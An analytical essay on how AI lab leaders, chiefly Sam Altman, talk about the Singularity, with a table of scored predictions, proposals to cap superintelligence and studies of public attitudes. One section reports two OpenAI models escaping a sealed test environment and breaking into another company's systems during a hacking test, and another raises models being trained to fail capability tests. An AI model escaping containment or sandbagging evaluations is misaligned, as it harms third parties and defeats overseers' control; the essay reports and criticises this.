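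The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed something similar among people who worked on nuclear missiles. The engineers who measured the missiles' accuracy knew how uncertain the measurements were, and so did many outside critics. The people in between, who were committed to the programme but didn't do the measuring, were the most certain. Chief executives are usually in the same position. When one of them sounds sure about superintelligence, it is worth checking whether the researchers who run the experiments are equally sure.

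## Changing dates, tested predictions and effects on the public

Altman has given three different accounts in eighteen months of where humanity stands in relation to the Singularity. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". On a podcast released on 25 July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and in December he put humanity "on the eve" of it. The sequence runs backwards, since the first statement describes a boundary already crossed and the last describes an event still to come.

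### Whether one definition fits all three

People use "the singularity" to mean accelerating change, an event or a limit on foresight. The table compares each meaning with each statement.

| Meaning | "Past the event horizon" (June 2025) | "In the singularity" (July 2026) | "On the eve" (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is accelerating | True | True | False, because it had already begun |
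| AI improves itself without people | True only if nobody could still prevent it | False | Possibly true |
| Nobody can foresee what comes next | False, because he was still making forecasts | Doubtful | Possibly true |

If the Singularity means accelerating change, it started at least eighteen months ago and can't still be about to happen. Altman's July statement was premature if the term means the moment when AI takes over its own improvement. Axios noted in August that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, and in December Altman himself described it as a button that nobody had pushed yet.

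Altman's December remarks best fit the idea of the singularity as a limit on foresight. Sanders reports that Altman told his interviewers he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, which puts the limit of his foresight a little over two years away. But in June 2025 he had published forecasts for 2026 and 2027, which seems inconsistent with already being past that limit. In July he was sure that the singularity would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

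A generous listener could make all three statements true by taking the black hole literally. That reading conflicts with Altman's current wish for AI companies to agree on limits, because nobody inside a black hole can slow down or turn back. An astronaut who crosses the event horizon falls for a while before reaching the singularity at the centre. Humanity would likewise have crossed the horizon by June 2025 and would now be close to the centre, and "in the singularity" would loosely mean "inside the black hole".

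So no ordinary definition fits all three. It may be unfair to read podcast remarks so literally, and Altman was partly borrowing other people's words in December. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that "the SF crowd" was right about the eve. In the same interview he asked how people were supposed to live through the singularity "now that AI can do discovery at this incredible rate", as if it had already arrived. He seems to use the word for a feeling, not tied to any date, that something enormous is happening.

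Other lab leaders have been more consistent, partly because they have committed to less. Musk wrote in the summer of 2026 that "AI is already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity". But computers have been superhuman at some things for decades, and Musk didn't say how many would amount to a Singularity. Hassabis's "foothills" could remain an accurate description for thirty years, because the term implies no date.

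Amodei's phrase, "the AI exponential", is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare it with the data once he says which quantity is growing. An exponential curve also has no special date to announce. But his forecasts are no milder than his rivals'. Axios reports that Anthropic thinks its models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, which many people would call the Singularity.

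### Whether an escaped model showed that it had come

Altman's July remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of a sealed test environment and broken into another company's systems while trying to complete a test of their hacking ability. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported the two events together and explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Musk linked the singularity to the break-in more directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the break-in.

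Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was only half of what a singularity would require. The models had crossed a boundary, but they hadn't set their own goals or shown that they could keep themselves running. They were working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

This is a good answer to the claim that the machines rebelled. It is less useful for deciding whether the Singularity has begun, because Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to choose their own goals. A machine that designed a better machine whenever someone asked would be enough. An assigned goal doesn't make a machine safe either, since these models caused damage while pursuing one.

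In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that systems like OpenAI's neither improve themselves nor exceed human intelligence, both of which a singularity requires.

Riemer and Peter base their argument about self-improvement on how the models work. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds. The weights don't change while people use the model, so the one that carried out the break-in learned nothing from it. To make a cleverer model, people have to start another training run. Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps with parts of this work, such as writing code and generating training data, but they say it always does so within a process that people started.

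They are right about the weights, but a machine can start an intelligence explosion without altering itself, by helping to build a better successor. An engineer can likewise design a faster computer without changing her own brain. The important question is how much of that work still depends on people. That share was falling quickly in 2026 by Anthropic's measurements, though people still chose the goals and checked the results.

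Riemer and Peter also deny that machines could "surpass" people, because "there is no single ladder" that both are climbing. Human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, while a model between prompts is "just a static mathematical object". Yet they say that AI will outperform nearly all of us at drafting a contract or writing code. If it came to outperform everyone at AI research, progress could accelerate even if there were no single scale of intelligence. Chalmers had already reformulated his argument in terms of programming ability to avoid relying on such a scale.

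Their best point is about "anthropomorphic seduction", the term they use for our habit of assuming that there must be a mind behind fluent text. This habit makes a security failure sound like an awakening, and talk of an agent "going rogue" shifts blame to the technology from the company that failed to contain it. ABC News quoted a milder lesson from OpenAI, that security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities".

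The break-in shows that the models were good at hacking and that their container was weak, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI research is speeding itself up. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if the Singularity can begin while daily life still seems normal, people could treat each new ability as another sign that it has arrived. This definition isn't very useful, because any alarming news story can satisfy it.

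### Altman's call for limits

On 30 November 2026, a week before the "eve of the singularity" interview, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.

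In the interview, Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and presented the limits on self-improvement as a conclusion he regretted. He said these limits mattered more to him than a promise to let everybody use new models before OpenAI used them for automated research.

Reporters disagree about who Altman wants to set the limits. Sanders writes that he wants governments to do it, while Stanciuc and Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) write that he wants AI laboratories to agree on them. The difference matters because a government can fine a company for breaking the law, but breaking an agreement with rivals may bring only embarrassment.

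In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem and companies then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In the proposal, he and Brockman now say that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding, which means that solving alignment would no longer be enough.

Altman has also stopped writing as if nobody could choose how far AI goes. In June 2025 he said that people didn't know how far beyond human intelligence they could go, "but we are about to find out", and he ended by hoping that humanity would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". In the new statement he asks people to make "deliberate choices" about the world they want, and one of those choices is to stop at a certain level, at least for a while.

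The proposal is less of a change in position than it looks. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year. The proposal also rests on the same forecast as before, because a limit on superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence is coming. A reader who finds the proposal responsible may accept the forecast without noticing.

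The hardest part would be measuring intelligence "relative to people". GPT-6 Astra solves physics problems that would take a world expert a day, but the best systems still fail most tasks that involve a whole research project. Whether such a system is above or below the human level depends on which tasks are compared. An enforceable limit would have to name the tasks and scores, and someone would have to stop companies from training models to fail the test.

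Landymore (2026) thinks the headline of *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* could have come from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since Altman runs OpenAI, one of the biggest AI laboratories, and could slow down. Altman could answer that his rivals would then overtake him, which is why he wants shared limits. That answer would be more convincing if OpenAI named a level at which it would stop.

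Amodei published an essay on the same day that called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Amodei's company, Anthropic, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The promised two-week wait would only slightly slow a laboratory that produced a new model every three months, from four cycles a year to about three and a half. It would matter much more if AI ever cut the cycle to a day, because the company could then complete only about 24 cycles a year instead of 365. Toby Ord's work on intelligence explosions shows that any fixed minimum wait also prevents a mathematical infinity. But Anthropic would have to keep the promise when delay would hurt it most, and its competitors haven't made the same promise.

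### Which predictions came true

A prediction is easiest to judge when the forecaster gives a definite event and a deadline. The table below groups some well-known predictions by outcome as of December 2026, based on the ordinary meaning of their words.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Hit, mainly in programming |
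| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive | End of 2026 | Hit |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | Someone will probably build an ultraintelligent machine | End of 2000 | Miss |
| Musk, November 2023 | "Digital God" will arrive before courts decide the copyright suits | First judgments, in 2025 | Miss |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will be able to beat everyone | None | Miss, by 1997 |
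| Piet Hut, 1997 | A computer may need a hundred years to beat people at Go | About 2097 | Miss, in 2016 |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No model will learn from text alone that pushing a table moves the things on it | None | Miss, by 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | AI will reach human-level intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity will come, and people will merge with machines | 2045 | Open |
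| Amodei, 2025 | AI will beat people "in almost everything" | 2027 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence is "possible" in "a few thousand days" | Unclear | Too vague |
| Musk, June 2026 | Money will stop being relevant "at some point in the future" | None | Too vague |

Altman's short-range forecasts have done well. Fortune (2025) reported his forecast about agents in January 2025, and by the end of that year many programmers were handing whole tasks to AI. He expected systems with novel insights to arrive in 2026, and that year brought proofs of famous conjectures and an answer to a problem about jamming that a Nobel laureate had failed to solve for ten years. But Altman could see unreleased models, and his forecasts were partly plans, because he runs a company that was trying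 to build these systems.

Morris (2024) quotes Altman's long-range forecast, including its exclamation mark, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and five thousand is the middle of 2038. Altman said only that superintelligence was possible in that time, so he wouldn't be wrong even if it never arrived.

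Altman was a little more definite in a German newspaper interview in September 2025. According to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people can't. Pocket calculators already do things people can't, so the prediction depends on what counts as "extraordinarily capable". He also said that within another couple of years AI might make discoveries that humans couldn't make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes close to such a discovery, but people might have been able to find it without AI.

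Words like "may" and "likely" make such forecasts hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce. If he meant 90 per cent, his score is an excellent 0.01. If he meant 30 per cent, it is 0.49, which is worse than tossing a coin. He can take credit for the prediction now and would have had an excuse if it had failed.

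One version of Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is testable. In 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass Turing's test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview every candidate for two hours. That is far harder than the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 did well, because a judge with two hours can keep returning to an inconsistency. Many experts thought Kurzweil was eccentric in 2002, but he now looks quite likely to win.

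This supports his date of 2045 less than one might expect. Even if machines converse like people by 2029, as he predicts, people may not merge with them sixteen years later, because the merger also depends on surgery, biology and many willing patients.

The sceptics in the table each took one task to be a reliable sign of something much deeper, and engineers found another way to do the task. Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought a program would need general intelligence to beat anyone at chess, but Deep Blue managed without it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought models could never learn some facts about the physical world from text because they were too obvious for anyone to write down. Chatbots were soon correctly answering his question about an object on a table. Hut, an astrophysicist, expected computers to need a century to beat people at Go, but they did it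 in 19 years.

These sceptical predictions are famous because they failed, so they don't show how often sceptics are wrong. Anyone who doubted Good's date in 1965 was right. Hut also said "may", so a strict scorer who excuses Altman's prediction because it was hedged must excuse Hut's too. The failures are a reason to distrust anyone who says a machine will never do a particular task, but they don't show that a machine that can do many such tasks will go on to end ageing.

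### What Americans think of the pace

The public appears uneasy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76 per cent to 54.

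About eight in ten respondents said that keeping AI under human control should be an important priority for the government, with little difference between supporters of the two parties. But 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

Altman's call for limits two months later therefore matched what most Americans already wanted, though that doesn't show why he made it. The poll also can't show where the unease came from. People may have heard lab leaders talk about superintelligence or lost work to a chatbot. Measuring the effect of the language requires an experiment in which some people see it and others don't.

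### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have often complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second split its sample between the United States and Britain.

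Participants read five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on their group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

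The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February, and by 0.25 points when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

The evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms is weak and inconsistent. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual standard of significance after correcting for the number of tests. In June, the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. The June figures imply a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect of this kind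 is unlikely.

The experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines. Distraction could still happen elsewhere, for instance if a minister spends the limited time available for AI on extinction risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation unsettled.

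*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry more about extinction. If so, the critics have reversed cause and effect.

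Campaigners complain instead that talk of extinction doesn't move people enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in a story about the end of the species. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and report that a test on 1,063 people supported this. They want to find messages that mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to get the answer right and perhaps also a reason to hope for a clear one.

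### God, robots and trust in AI

If people thought of AI as a god, they might trust its advice more. The best-known experiments on religion and AI advice seemed to point that way. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who had thought about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendation instead of a person's, on subjects from films and food to investment funds and dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes.

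They also found a link between religion and the use of automated financial advisers in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries. This is only a correlation, and countries differ in many other ways.

The experimental result hasn't held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online, closely following the original procedures. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, FORRT's entry in a database of replications, records the attempt as a failure and lists correlations from 0.00 to 0.03. Even a correlation of 0.03 would mean that thinking about God explained less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers.

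In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) say the effect may depend on whether participants properly follow the instruction to think about God, and on what they already thought of AI. That is possible, but the effect would then be much less general than the original title suggests. Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments.

Even if the effect were real, it would be weak evidence about the phrase "digital god", because Karataş and Cutright asked people to think about God, not to think of AI as a god. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for the idea.

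Spatola and Urbanska (2020) compared attitudes to AI and gods more directly in *God-like robots*. They asked 76 psychology students in France to rate gods, AI, robots, humans and animals using questions from a psychological scale of attitudes towards God, such as whether each could be trusted to protect them. Students with negative feelings about AI and robots also tended to have negative feelings about gods. The link between positive feelings was much weaker. Attitudes to humans had no connection with either.

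In a second experiment, 49 people had to decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. A phrase flashed up for a quarter of a second before each string.

| Phrase shown first | Neutral words (milliseconds) | Religious words (milliseconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine entities | 662 | 603 | 59 |
| Artificial entities | 652 | 593 | 59 |
| Natural entities | 653 | 645 | 8 |
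| Control phrase | 662 | 660 | 2 |

A phrase about artificial beings sped up people's recognition of religious words as much as a phrase about gods did. Spatola and Urbanska conclude that people understand AI partly through their ideas of the divine. They also suggest that people may simply group gods and robots together as things that are "not like me".

The samples were small and predate ChatGPT, and the students rated their own knowledge of AI as very low. More than a billion people now use AI, and those who use it for routine tasks like fixing spreadsheets may no longer associate it with sanctuaries. Making that association also isn't the same as worshipping AI.

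Research on religious people gives mixed results. In two studies with 695 Americans, Zheng and Law (2026) found in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that religious people were receptive to moral guidance from AI, contrary to a common assumption. *God or the machine* (2026) links stronger religious belief to more negative attitudes towards AI, including in a sample of 411 religious Americans. Both findings could be true, since someone can dislike AI in general and still ask it for advice.

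Learning about AI may also affect religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI reduced religious conviction more than reading about other sciences did. If that result holds up, talk of godlike machines might weaken some people's faith in God without leading them to put faith in machines.

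### Claims that still need a test

None of these experiments tested the most common claims about the lab leaders' language. Pethokoukis suggested that Altman's essay weakens resistance by making superintelligence seem inevitable. Wiener feared that people would hand dangerous decisions to machines they took to be objective, and calling a machine a god might encourage that. Both are plausible claims about cause and effect, but the studies of extinction headlines and of thoughts about God can't confirm them.

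The claim about inevitability would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give half the participants a passage from "The Gentle Singularity" in Altman's wording, in which the singularity "happens bit by bit". The other half would read a version in which named companies build superintelligence and could decide not to. Everyone would then say whether governments should slow AI down. If about 64 per cent of one group said yes, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Hoes and Gilardi recruited that many people for each of their smaller experiments.
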